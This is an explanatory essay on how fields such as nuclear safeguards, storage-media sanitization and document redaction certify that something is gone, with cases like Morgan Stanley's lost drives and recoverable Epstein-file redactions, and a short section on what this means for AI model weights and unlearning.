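# How other fields certify deletion and dismantlement, and what carries over to AI model weights

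## What it means to certify that something is gone

Certifying removal means signing a statement that something no longer exists, so that outsiders can rely on it. People ask for such statements about erased disks, redacted documents, health records with the names removed, former nuclear sites, finished cleanups, missiles and bombers, nuclear warheads, chemical weapons stockpiles, abandoned weapons programmes and, lately, AI models.

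Proving that something is absent is harder than proving that it is present. Someone can prove there is a mouse in a house by showing the mouse, but no single observation proves there is no mouse. That claim has to rest on a search that found nothing, a record of what came in and went out, or a witness who saw the thing removed or destroyed. Searchers miss what they did not look at or did not recognise. A record is only as reliable as whoever kept it, and that is often the party with something to gain. A witness can vouch for what happened to the object they saw, but cannot rule out a second one elsewhere.

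Searches are decent at ruling out large quantities but poor at ruling out a single small item, which is a problem where one item is enough to do harm. Suppose one of 100 sealed boxes in a warehouse contains contraband. An inspector who opens ten at random has a 10% chance of picking the right box, and if she recognises the contraband nine times out of ten, her chance of catching it falls to 9%. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary of inspection terms (IAEA, 2022) likewise divides detection into the probability of selecting a bad item and the probability of identifying it as bad. To have a 90% chance of even picking the one bad box, the inspector must open 90. If five boxes are bad, opening 37 gives her a 90% chance of picking at least one of them.

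The IAEA, whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, concedes that absolute assurance is impossible and offers "credible assurances" instead. For example, its "broader conclusion" about a country states that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities. The agency reaches this conclusion after an evaluation that found no indications of diverted material, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Because the conclusion rests on an absence of findings, its reliability depends on how thoroughly the agency looked.

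### The parts of a certificate

Suppose a house that once contained asbestos is for sale, and the buyer wants to know that the asbestos is gone. The seller, who claims it is gone, is the prover, and the buyer, who has to be convinced, is the verifier. The seller's list of where the asbestos was (kitchen ceiling, boiler cupboard, garage roof) is the declaration. A standard defines what counts as gone, for example no boards left and a count of airborne fibres below some limit. Any fibres that remain are the residual, and the limit exists because nobody can get the count to zero. The evidence might be photographs, receipts from the waste site and air samples. Somebody signs and dates the certificate, and the date matters because a later owner could bring asbestos back, for example by putting up a second-hand garage roof.

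ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines most of the terms needed here, which testers and inspectors use across industries. A "specified requirement" is a stated need or expectation, and verification is the confirmation of truthfulness through objective evidence. An attestation is a statement, issued after a decision, that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of the requirement. Every attestation has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics that it covers. Scope is often decisive, because a certificate that covers only the garage doesn't show anything about the kitchen.

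ISO/IEC also classify attestations by who makes them. In a house sale, a statement signed by the seller is a first-party attestation, even if a consultant hired and controlled by the seller does the work. A surveyor acting for the buyer is a second party. A third party is independent of the seller and has no interest in using the house, and ISO/IEC call only a third party's attestation "certification". In the broader everyday sense, a certificate is any signed statement by a named party that a stated thing has gone, to a stated standard, on stated evidence, so readers have to check who signed it before deciding how much to believe. ISO/IEC use "declaration" for a first party's own attestation, but nuclear inspectors use it for a state's report of what it has, which is the meaning that matters for removal.

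A certificate also has a period of validity. ISO/IEC use "surveillance" for repeating the assessment so that the statement stays valid, and they allow the issuer to suspend or withdraw it if the requirement is no longer met. A certificate of removal can fail because the thing comes back or because someone finds out that it was never removed. Regular re-inspection guards against a return, but it helps much less with asbestos that the surveyor missed, unless he looks somewhere new.

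### Correctness, completeness and the two wrong verdicts

A declaration is correct if the items it lists are as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A surveyor can confirm a house seller's declaration that the garage roof was asbestos and has been removed, but the house may still have undeclared asbestos lagging on the pipes under the floor.

The surveyor checks correctness by working down the list. To check completeness, he has to search for things missing from the list, and the work this takes depends on how many places could hide them. Small objects could be almost anywhere. IAEA inspectors used to concentrate on nuclear material at declared sites. Then undeclared material and activities were found at undeclared locations, in states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In 1993 the agency began a programme to better verify completeness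 as well as correctness. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states supply more information and give inspectors more access. In 1999 the agency drew its first "broader conclusion", a finding that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities.

Even a well-designed check will sometimes lead the verifier to accept a claim of removal when the thing is still there (a false acceptance) or to reject a claim that is true (a false rejection). A 2012 guide to measurement uncertainty from OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, and its partner bodies calls the probabilities of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, respectively. In a house sale, a false acceptance can damage the buyer's lungs, while a false rejection can make the seller strip a house that was already clean.

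With a given instrument, lowering the risk of a false pass raises the risk of a false fail. Say the fibre limit is 10 units and the meter can be off by as much as 2 in either direction. If the surveyor passes every house that reads below 10, some houses with a true level of 11 will pass. If he passes only readings below 8, none of those houses will pass, but most houses with a legal level of 9 will fail. A more accurate meter would reduce both risks. Without one, somebody has to choose between them. OIML and its partners class the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, which depends on the consequences of getting it wrong and has to be made before their mathematics can be applied.

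The IAEA publishes some of the error rates it accepts. In statistical tests on nuclear material accounts, it generally sets the probability of a false alarm (reporting a loss where there was none) at a small value such as 1%. When deciding how many items to sample, it commonly uses target detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%. At 20%, inspectors would miss a real problem about four times in five. That rate is easier to defend for one of many checks than for a single check, provided a state cannot know which items inspectors will pick. The agency counts on the risk of early detection to deter states, though it calls the level of deterrence essentially non-quantifiable. A low detection probability is harder to defend for a one-off removal, since there may be no second visit.

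### Copies, capability and information

So far "gone" has had an obvious meaning, because asbestos is either in the house or out of it. In many other cases, people use "gone" to mean one of three things, and each needs its own test.

Destroying copies means leaving no retained instance of an item or file, so a single surviving instance means the destruction is incomplete. Before anyone can verify this, they have to agree on what counts as an instance (whether a photocopy or an early draft does, for example) and whose holdings to check. The hard part is usually making sure that no instance has been missed.

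Eliminating a capability means making it too slow or costly to regain, even if copies exist. Elimination is therefore measured by the time, money and skill needed to restore the capability. One such measure is the IAEA's conversion time, the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal components of an explosive device. The IAEA estimates 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, 1–3 weeks for pure compounds, 1–3 months for material in irradiated fuel, and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. These figures assume that the necessary facilities exist, the processes have been tested and the rest of the device is ready, and they exclude transport and final assembly. Conversion would take longer for a state with no conversion plant, so a claim about capability means little unless it states its assumptions.

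Some standards include the assumed recovery effort in their definitions. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the American standards institute's guide to wiping storage devices, defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The IAEA can stop safeguarding nuclear material once it has become "practicably irrecoverable", even if recovery is still possible in principle.

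Reducing information means lowering what an observer can infer from material that somebody keeps or releases, as measured by how much the material improves the observer's guess. Suppose one of an office's 20 employees writes a letter of complaint, and the company circulates it without the name. A colleague who knows nothing else starts with a 1 in 20 chance of guessing the writer, or 5%. If the letter mentions working nights, and only four people in the office do, her chance rises to 1 in 4, or 25%, even though the name has been removed. If it also mentions twins, and only one of those four has twins, her chance is 100%. The improvement depends on what the observer already knew, so a colleague who had already heard the whole story learns nothing from the letter.

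The same idea has a general form. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state a bound, inspired by research on data privacy, for two random outcomes X and Y and every set S of possible results:

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

The bound must also hold with X and Y swapped. Let X be what an observer sees after a removal, and Y what she would have seen if the thing had never been there. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two situations apart. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, e^ε is about 1.105, so no result can be more than about 10.5% more likely in one situation than in the other. An observer who starts out thinking the two situations equally likely can then become at most about 52.5% sure which one she is in. The δ is a small allowance for results that exceed the e^ε ratio.

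Something can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. If a restaurant shreds the only card with its sauce recipe, no copy exists, but the cook who remembers the recipe can write it out again. If a boatbuilder's workshop burns down while the plans sit in a fireproof safe, the plans survive, but nobody will build a boat there for a year. If a newspaper blurs a man's face in a photograph and destroys the original, no sharp copy survives and no technician can restore the face, but his neighbours can still identify him from the dog and the front door.

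A certificate can mislead even when everyone in these stories is honest. The restaurant can truthfully certify that it has destroyed every copy of the recipe. A rival might conclude that the restaurant can no longer make the sauce, but the certificate only covers copies of the recipe and doesn't rule out that capability.

### Model weights and unlearning

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how an AI model behaves. They sit in files that anyone with access can copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall them once a developer has published them. "Unlearning" is commonly and loosely used to mean changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge or abilities. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, so that the result is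 nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can find and delete one piece of information in the weights as they could delete a row from a database. The dependable way to remove the data's influence is to train a new model without the data, which is expensive, and even a model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still produce something very like him. Many methods therefore only suppress the model's outputs, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, treats this as the more pragmatic course because full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. All three questions therefore apply to a weights file. Does any copy survive, on a server, in a backup or on somebody's laptop? If every copy is gone, what would it cost to train an equivalent,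 and if the developer kept the model but altered it, how much further training would restore the old ability? What could someone with the altered model still work out about the material that the developer meant to remove?

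## Erasing storage media and certifying the erasure

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is. The contents stay on the drive until new data overwrites them, and whoever gets the drive next may be able to read them. A company that sells or scraps its old computers therefore has to remove the data first, and its customers need some reason to believe it did.

The first edition of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published in 2006, asked for "reasonable assurance" that nobody could easily retrieve the data, but did not specify whose attempts the erasure had to withstand. By the 2014 revision, which Regenscheid, Feldman and Witte (2015) summarise in *NIST Special Publication 800-88, Revision 1*, the guidelines judged an erasure by the effort needed to undo it. NIST kept this test in Revision 2, issued in September 2025. The owner therefore has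 to decide how hard an attacker might try, since a government laboratory may be able to read a drive that a curious buyer could not read by plugging it into a laptop.

### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST defines three methods of erasing a device, called clear, purge and destroy. It published a draft of Revision 2 in July 2025, and the final text keeps the three methods but changes some details.

To clear a device, the owner replaces the data everywhere an ordinary user can reach, for example by overwriting a drive with zeros. A factory reset also counts if a phone offers nothing better. Clearing is meant to protect against an attacker who has no special tools and sees only what the device shows to any user. People used to overwrite hard drives many times, in some cases 39, but in the draft NIST advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection. Overwriting can also miss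 part of the device. In NIST's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical storage, but the user can reach only 900 GB. The drive keeps the other 124 GB in reserve to improve its speed and lifespan, and that space may still hold old data.

Purging protects against a much stronger attacker, such as a state with the best laboratory techniques available, and may leave the device reusable. The owner usually does it with commands built into the device, which can reach areas that ordinary reading and writing cannot. Depending on the device, such a command may overwrite the data, erase whole blocks of memory or destroy an encryption key.

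Destroying, like purging, is meant to protect the data from an attacker with a laboratory, but it also makes the device unusable for storage. The owner can burn it, melt it or break it into tiny particles. Shooting a hole through it is not enough, because a laboratory might still read the rest. The draft also advises against shredding or pulverising devices unless their data is among the least sensitive, because modern devices are harder and each fragment holds more data.

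These categories are still unsettled. NIST's draft called degaussing, which exposes a device to a strong magnetic field, a potential destruction technique. The final text states that it "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique", according to Connolly in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for Blancco, which sells erasure software. Some newer magnetic drives need a stronger field than existing degaussers can produce, and the field may break a device without erasing it. In January 2026, *The Storage Security Shake-Up*, by Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, still listed the classification of degaussing as an open question. Chandramouli and Hibbard also wrote the NIST guidelines.

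The choice of method depends on how sensitive the data is and where the device is going. The final text recommends purge over clear whenever purge is possible and, according to Connolly, advises destruction when a device with highly sensitive data leaves the organisation. In the draft, NIST let owners of moderately confidential data use clear if they accepted that someone with enough time and skill might recover some of it.

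### Reading the chips after erasure

Much of the difficulty comes from solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in flash memory chips. A hard disk can write a new version of a file over the old one, but a flash chip can't, because it writes data one page at a time and can only erase a whole block, typically 64 to 256 pages. When the user saves a new version, the drive writes it to an empty page and updates an internal map to point to it. The old version stays on the chip, invisible to the computer, until the drive erases that block.

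*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) describes a search for these leftovers. The researchers filled drives with a recognisable pattern, applied an erasure technique, took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Their equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated a simpler version would cost as little as $200. After saving 1,000 small files on one drive, they found up to 16 old copies of some of them on its chips.

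They then tested the erase commands built into 12 flash drives, three of which were USB devices. Four of the 12 did not support the commands. One of the other eight encrypted its data, so the researchers could not tell whether the command had worked. Four of the remaining seven erased their data reliably. Two had a bug that made the command fail unless the drive had recently been reset, but they reported the failure. The last drive reported success, but all of its data was intact and a computer could still open its file system.

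Overwriting an entire drive twice was usually enough, but on one drive about 1 GB of data survived 20 passes. On another, a commercial version of a four-pass American military standard either removed everything or left a single trace of the test pattern, depending on how the researchers had first filled the drive. They also degaussed seven flash chips with a machine that had been evaluated for the National Security Agency (NSA). All the data survived, which is unsurprising because flash memory does not store data magnetically.

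These results are old, and 12 drives are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole market. But they show that a drive can report that it erased its data when it didn't. Wei and colleagues concluded that each version of an erase command needs testing before anyone trusts it, and that drives should offer a way to verify the result.

The standards have changed a good deal since then. In 2011 a command to erase every block that held user data, including blocks the user could not reach, existed only in a draft specification, and none of the 12 drives supported it. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2883, a standard for sanitizing storage. SNIA, a storage industry association, said in its notice *IEEE P™ Standard for Sanitizing Storage* that existing guidance covered technologies "from the last decade" and that the new standard would add requirements for checking conformance.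 The international storage security standard, ISO/IEC 27040, now defers to IEEE 2883 on specific techniques (Suhler, 2024). In Revision 2, NIST likewise dropped its own instructions for every technique except cryptographic erase, and it refers readers to IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or a standard that their organisation has approved.

A manufacturer can still implement a well-specified command badly. In the draft, NIST admits that users may find it difficult or impossible to know how a device carries out an erasure. It suggests asking the vendor which areas each command misses and whether anyone has tested the command. The answers help, but unless someone has tested the drive, the buyer is still relying on the manufacturer's word.

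### Erasing part of a device

Often the owner wants to erase one file and keep everything else. This is harder than erasing the whole drive, because the owner has to find every place the drive has stored that file.

Wei and colleagues tried 13 published methods for erasing single files, drawn from government standards and commercial software. Most of them overwrote the file several times and then deleted it. None worked every time on both the SSDs and the USB drive. The researchers reported that 4% to 75% of the files' contents survived on the SSDs, although their detailed results include some much lower figures, down to 0.01% for one seven-pass method. On the USB drive, up to about 85% survived. They also tried deleting files and then overwriting all the free space 100 times, which left between 79% and 87% of the data on an SSD. The data survived because the software overwrote the addresses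 that the computer could see, while the drive wrote the new data somewhere else.

The researchers proposed having the drive's controller remove the old data, since it tracks where the old pages are. The controller could turn every remaining 1 on an old page into a 0 without erasing the whole block. This worked without errors on chips that stored one bit per cell, but on several denser chips it began to corrupt neighbouring data after a limited number of uses.

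In its 2025 draft, NIST prefers sanitizing a whole device to sanitizing part of it whenever possible, because sensitive data may lie outside the area the owner plans to erase, for example if the drive moved it away from a failing spot. The built-in erase commands also usually work on the whole device, so anyone erasing only part of it often has to overwrite the data with ordinary write commands.

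NIST allows partial erasure when erasing everything is impractical. Suppose a drive in a data centre holds the records of ten companies and one of them ends its contract. Wiping the whole drive would destroy the other nine companies' records. The data centre may reasonably erase only the departing company's part if it trusts the drive's mechanism for doing so and keeps the drive in its own building, where customers can access it only through ordinary commands. It can still wipe the whole drive before selling it.

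### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erase destroys the key needed to read the data and leaves the data in place, without requiring anyone to find every old page.

A self-encrypting drive holds a random key, which its controller uses to encrypt data before storing it and to decrypt the data when the owner reads it back. The owner cannot turn this encryption off. The drive may also hold a second key that encrypts the first. When the owner gives the erase command, the controller overwrites the first key, or the second if the drive uses one. This typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive is. The encrypted data remains, along with any old copies in the reserve area, but nobody can read it without the key.

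The data's safety then depends on whichever is easier, guessing the key or breaking the encryption. A key of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need about 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. But if a faulty random number generator could produce only 2⁴⁰ keys, or about a trillion, one of those computers could try them all in 18 minutes. The draft therefore tells buyers to find out how a drive generates its keys as well as how it encrypts its data.

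Cryptographic erase also requires that the drive encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it. If a clinic uses a drive unencrypted for a year and then turns encryption on, unencrypted patient records may remain in areas the drive hasn't overwritten, and destroying the key doesn't affect them. NIST advises against relying on cryptographic erase if sensitive data was ever stored unencrypted on the drive, or if nobody knows whether it was.

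The owner must also find and destroy every copy of the key. Some organisations back up their keys or leave a copy with another party (known as escrow) in case they lose their own. Anyone who holds a surviving copy can still read the drive. Encryption software that runs on the computer poses a similar problem, because it typically stores keys in places that other software can reach. If the organisation also backed up the data itself, it has to deal with those backups separately.

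A key is much easier to keep track of than a large collection of data, but it is also very easy to copy. A 256-bit key written in hexadecimal is 64 characters long and fits on a slip of paper. The owner therefore needs a reliable record of everyone who has held the key, including the people who run the backup system.

The draft says that cryptographic erase may be the only practical way to purge data from cloud storage, because customers have no access to the physical drives and cannot overwrite or shred them. In the final text, NIST also clarifies when it might be acceptable to use keys managed outside the storage device.

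Even after a key is properly destroyed, the encrypted data remains, and an attacker could keep it and wait for better computers. Connolly reports that the final text warns about this for data that will stay sensitive for a long time, and mentions quantum computing. Using one key for too much data could also let someone discover the key, a risk Chandramouli and colleagues consider high now that drives have grown so large. They point to a 2025 revision of the encryption standard behind most self-encrypting drives, which recommends at most 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) per key and sets a hard limit of 256 tebibytes.

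It is also hard to check from outside that the drive destroyed the key. Wei and colleagues could not confirm this by taking drives apart, since the chips hold scrambled data whether or not a copy of the key survives. They pointed to a hybrid method called SAFE, in which the drive destroys the key and then erases every block. An inspector can then take the drive apart and confirm that the blocks are empty, but this does not show that the drive destroyed the key.

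A sample vendor statement in the draft shows why buyers should read such statements closely. The fictional manufacturer discloses that its drive does not encrypt its device logs and keeps them after the erasure. It also discloses that if the drive finds a defect where it stores a key, the drive tries to overwrite that location, continues, and reports success if everything else worked.

### Verification, validation and the certificate

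NIST distinguishes verification, which means checking whether the erasure operation completed successfully, from validation, which means checking whether the operation got rid of the data.

If a technician puts an SSD through a degausser and the machine runs normally and reports no fault, the operation passes verification. It should still fail validation, because a magnetic field is unlikely to erase flash memory. Validation should also fail if a shredder works correctly but leaves pieces 50% larger than the organisation allows, or if someone overwrites only the user-visible part of a drive whose reserve area may also hold sensitive data.

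For most methods that leave the device usable, the draft has the technician check completion reports, errors and the health of the device, but read back a sample of the contents only if his organisation requires it. This is a weakness, because the drive that falsely reported success in 2011 would have passed a check of its completion report, while anyone who tried to open a file would have caught the failure. Reading a sample still cannot reveal old copies that the drive hides from the computer. Finding those means taking the drive apart, which doesn't help someone who wants to sell it. A buyer of many identical drives could take a few apart to learn more about the rest, provided they all ran the same internal software.

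Chandramouli and colleagues list "What constitutes 'proof' of sanitization?" among the open questions. In the meantime, what the owner usually gets is a certificate.

NIST's draft calls for one certificate per device. It should give the manufacturer, model and serial number, any property number the organisation assigned, the type of storage and where the device came from. It should also record the method (clear, purge or destroy), the technique, the tool and its version, how the technician verified the result and, if known, where the device went next. The people who did the verification and validation should sign the certificate and give their names, positions and contact details, with the date and place. The organisation can also record how confidential the device was before and after, and whether backups exist and where. Connolly notes that the final version adds a mention of validation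 to the certificate.

This is a good record of what happened to one device, but it cannot show that the organisation sent every device for sanitizing. If a company owned 1,000 drives and holds 990 flawless certificates, somebody has to compare the certificates with a list of everything the company ever owned to notice the other ten. In the terms used for declarations, the certificates help with correctness, and the list is needed for completeness. NIST therefore recommends keeping records when a device enters the organisation, when it leaves the place where people last used it, and when it arrives for sanitizing. If nobody recorded the ten drives when they entered the organisation, the comparison won't reveal that they are missing, because the list will also contain only 990 drives.

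### Morgan Stanley's missing drives

Connolly cites a 2026 Blancco survey in which over 30% of enterprises had suffered a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from redeployed drives or devices that still held data. The survey covers only leaks that companies noticed and were willing to report, and Blancco sells data-erasure products. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives a much more detailed account of how drives leave a company's control in *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022). The brokerage firm agreed to pay a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

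In 2016 Morgan Stanley closed two data centres, in New York State and Ohio, and hired a moving company to take away about 4,900 devices. Many held no data, but they included 53 storage units containing a total of about 1,000 hard drives. The movers also took about 8,000 backup tapes. The moving company had no experience of destroying data. Under the contract, a specialist firm was supposed to wipe the devices and resell them, with most of the money going to Morgan Stanley. The contract also called for inventories and certificates of destruction.

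At first this mostly happened. The specialist logged each device in a database that Morgan Stanley could have checked at any time. It issued certificates for the devices it destroyed, and for those it wiped and resold, it recorded the wiping in the database. Nobody at Morgan Stanley looked at the database or spoke to the specialist. Then, early in the project, the movers stopped using the specialist, so the database entries and certificates stopped too.

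The movers began selling the devices to a second technology firm, which Morgan Stanley had never vetted and did not know about. That firm could have wiped the drives, but nobody asked it to, and it understood that someone already had. It issued "certificates of indemnification", in which it stated only that it had taken possession of the devices and accepted the risk of loss. The movers forwarded these to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction. The certificates carried the second firm's name and logo, so anyone who read them could have seen that an unfamiliar firm had the drives and that nobody claimed to have wiped them. Morgan Stanley did not read them and kept paying the movers for wiping.

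The storage units offered some accidental protection because they split data across several drives, and a reader needed most of the drives in the right order. Morgan Stanley's rules warned against transporting several drives from one unit together unless the transport was secure. But the movers left the drives in their shelves, and the second firm resold the shelves with the drives inside.

Morgan Stanley found out in October 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, when a computer consultant in Oklahoma emailed that he had bought hard drives from an online auction site and could access the firm's data. The firm bought the drives back and began to investigate. In June 2021 it recovered another 14 from a different buyer, and 13 of them together contained at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. When the SEC issued its order in September 2022, the vast majority of the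 hard drives were still missing, and Morgan Stanley had notified about 15 million customers.

The evidence for the tapes was even weaker. In January 2018 Morgan Stanley emailed the second firm to ask what had happened to them. The firm replied that it had sent them for incineration in June 2016, although its lot number differed from the one Morgan Stanley had quoted. According to the SEC, that reply is the only evidence that anyone destroyed the 8,000 tapes.

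On another job, in 2017, the movers handled 61 servers in New Jersey and supplied a certificate listing the servers, but Morgan Stanley's rules required it to list each of the 244 drives inside them. The movers sent a new version, but its serial numbers did not match Morgan Stanley's records. This looked like a break in the chain of custody, the record showing that the drives someone destroyed were the same ones that left the building. In fact, each drive carried several serial numbers, and the two companies had copied down different ones. Nobody could check the drives because they had already been destroyed, so Morgan Stanley had to settle the matter with information from the manufacturers.

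The firm also lost track of devices in its branches. In 2019 it retired about 500 machines that stored fragments of recently opened documents, and in February 2020 it realised that four were missing. A fuller inventory in 2021, which included devices retired earlier, found another 38 missing. These machines could encrypt their data, but Morgan Stanley did not turn the feature on until 2018, and because of a manufacturer's flaw the feature then encrypted only new data. Some of the older data stayed unencrypted, so destroying the keys would not have protected it.

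## Redactions that left the text recoverable

Redacting a document means removing the sensitive parts and releasing the rest. As with erasing part of a drive, someone has to find every place that contains the sensitive words. Redaction is riskier, because the file goes to the people who are not supposed to read those words, and they can examine it for as long as they like.

Most redacted documents are now released as PDFs, which store each page as a list of drawing instructions. One instruction might draw a string of letters at a given position, and another might draw a black rectangle over them. The reader sees only the black bar, but the letters are still in the file. A PDF can also hold images, annotations and metadata (information about the document, such as its author), and PDF Tools' *The hidden layers of PDF redaction* warns that any of these may contain something sensitive.

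### Text left under the box

In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, filed a response to prosecutors who accused him of lying to them after a plea deal. Black bars covered several passages, but the Guardian reporter Jon Swaine could read some of the hidden text by copying it into a new document, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. One passage revealed that prosecutors thought Manafort had lied about giving polling data to Konstantin Kilimnik, an associate whom they had connected to Russian intelligence, WYSU (2019) reported. The defence had disclosed information that prosecutors had properly redacted in their own filing, according to the ABA Journal's *How to redact a PDF and protect your clients*.

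Accounts differ on how this happened. Perkins Coie's *When Redactions Don't Redact* says the lawyers used Adobe Acrobat's highlighting function, set to black. The Eclectic Light Company's *PDF without Adobe* (2019) attributes the failure to PDFium, a program with no real redaction function. Either way, someone covered the text without deleting it.

Software sold for redaction can have the same flaw. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, tested 11 redaction tools and found two that left the full text under the box, though both makers have since fixed this. They also searched an archive of about 10 million US court documents and found 710 with readable text under the boxes. This text included 6,541 names and sometimes entire paragraphs. The failure rate among documents that needed redacting must be higher than 710 in 10 million, because most court documents never needed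 it.

The US Justice Department began publishing its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, in December 2025. Within days, people on social media were copying redacted text from under the black bars. One recovered line, from a civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate, alleged that the defendants had tried to conceal crimes by paying "large sums of money to participant-witnesses", according to The Washington Times (2025).

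The recoverable text probably came from court exhibits that the department had released earlier, not from the new files. In *A case study in PDF forensics*, Wyatt (2025) examined a small random sample of the 4,085 PDFs released on 19 December and found that the department had blacked out the page images themselves, with no text underneath. Wyatt, who is chief technology officer of the PDF Association, a trade body, then traced a few of the reports of recoverable text to the earlier exhibits, which had black boxes drawn over text that was still in the file. *Defective Redactions in DOJ Court Filing Archive* (2026), from an independent project, puts the number of affected court filings at about 12,000, but that figure is tentative until someone else confirms it.

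### Guessing a name from its gap

Even if a tool deletes the letters, it usually leaves a gap of the same width so that the rest of the line stays where it was. In most fonts an "m" is wider than an "i", so a reader can rule out any name that does not fit the gap.

Suppose a report says that one of a firm's five employees took money from the till, and the name is missing. Bland and colleagues list the width of each letter in Times New Roman, in the font's own units. J is 797, o and n are 1,024 each, e is 909 and s is 797, so "Jones" comes to 4,551. The same sum for all five employees gives:

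| Name | Width in font units | Width in 12-point type |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 4,551 | 9.4 mm |
| Clark | 4,551 | 9.4 mm |
| Davis | 4,778 | 9.9 mm |
| Smith | 4,894 | 10.1 mm |
| Brown | 5,576 | 11.5 mm |

If the gap is 4,551 units wide, only Jones and Clark fit, and the reader's chance of guessing correctly rises from 20% to 50%. If the next sentence refers to the culprit as "she" and only Clark is a woman, the reader knows for certain that it is Clark. In Courier, where every letter has the same width, the gap would reveal only the number of letters in the name. That would rule out a longer name such as Robertson, but none of the five candidates, because all their names have five letters.

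A PDF saved from Microsoft Word can reveal more about a redacted name than its width. When Word saves a document as a PDF, it uses internal letter widths that differ slightly from the font's. It adds up the differences from left to right along the line, and when the total passes about 0.013 mm in 12-point type, it shifts a letter to compensate. The letters of a name contribute to that total, so they can affect the position of letters after it. Several redaction tools delete the name but keep these shifts, which might distinguish Jones from Clark even though the two names leave gaps of the same width.

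Bland and colleagues simulated redactions of American surnames in newspaper text, then guessed the most common surname that matched what was left. In 10-point Times New Roman, guesses based only on the width would have been right 28% of the time. Also using the shifts that Word 2007–2016 adds raised this to 59%, and to 81% in Calibri, which was Word's default font for years. They estimate that a typical Word document leaks about 13 bits of information about a surname. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 13 bits can be enough to pick one person out of about 8,000, such as the staff of a large company.

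Redacted names were harder to recover from real documents. The researchers searched about 3,000 files released under the Freedom of Information Act and 19,000 reports by government inspectors general, which together contained about 58,000 redactions. They used only files that matched Word's pattern of shifts, because that pattern reveals the most information, and tried to recover only names that were the first redaction on their line. This left 711 redactions in the Freedom of Information Act files and 58 in the inspector general reports.

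In 421 of these 769 cases, no name on their list fitted. In the rest, they narrowed a list of about 7 million entries to a median of 494 candidates in the first collection and 1,081 in the second. The paper also mentions a list of 15 billion for this test, but the reductions it reports fit the smaller one. They narrowed only three redactions to a single name. They did better on nine redactions in a collection of historical security documents, where the missing words were nationalities and the list had only 509 entries, and narrowed five of them to one word.

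A stranger learns little from 494 candidates, but a colleague with a staff list may need only one more clue. Someone could also name the wrong person. The researchers tested two court documents in which they already knew the redacted name, and were left with 24 candidates in one and 210 in the other. Both sets included the right name. An earlier version of *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) reported that the right name was only the 14th most common in the first set and the 127th in the second, so anyone who picked the most common name would have been wrong both times. The researchers also estimate that in about 17% of their real cases, the name list produced matches but did not contain the true name. They therefore describe the method as ruling names out.

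Blurring text or breaking it into coarse squares is worse than covering it with a bar. Hill, Zhou and colleagues used a fairly simple statistical model to recover both short and long passages from images redacted in these ways (*On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction*, 2016). Enough of each letter's shape survives for a computer to identify it.

### The same words somewhere else

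A redactor can remove a name from the page and still leave it elsewhere in the file. Bland and colleagues mention a European Union contract with AstraZeneca whose PDF bookmarks disclosed funding information, and a transcript of an interview with Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell whose index revealed redacted material about Bill Clinton. ASCII.jp's *黒塗りPDFからの情報漏洩* (2026) describes a Japanese company that published an apology after one of its executives made offensive remarks in a lecture. The PDF's author field contained what appeared to be the executive's own name, so readers suspected that he had written the apology himself, and the criticism grew.

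Earlier versions of a PDF can also survive. PDF software can save an edit by adding it to the end of the file and leaving the original in place, much as an SSD keeps old pages after the user saves a new version. Wyatt found two such additions in the first of the Epstein PDFs. One contained a metadata record that ordinary PDF software would not display, which listed the programs the department had used to process the file. The record did no harm, but the department had tried to remove the metadata from these files and missed it.

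Sometimes the redacted text survives in another version of the document. Kaur (2025), in *Word of the Week*, notes that the Justice Department blacked out Trump's name in one version of an Epstein document and left it visible in another. An inspector could not discover this from the redacted version alone and would have to compare everything the department has released, which becomes very difficult with millions of pages.

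The department's later releases also included unredacted names. The Independent's *Epstein files reveal sensitive private information despite redaction efforts* recounts that the Associated Press found police reports naming several of Epstein's victims, including some who had never identified themselves publicly. The law had given the department 30 days, and the department had pulled hundreds of lawyers off other work to review the files. It blamed technical or human errors, took down many of the files and said it was working to publish corrected versions. Taking down a file does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

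### Delete, flatten, re-export and inspect

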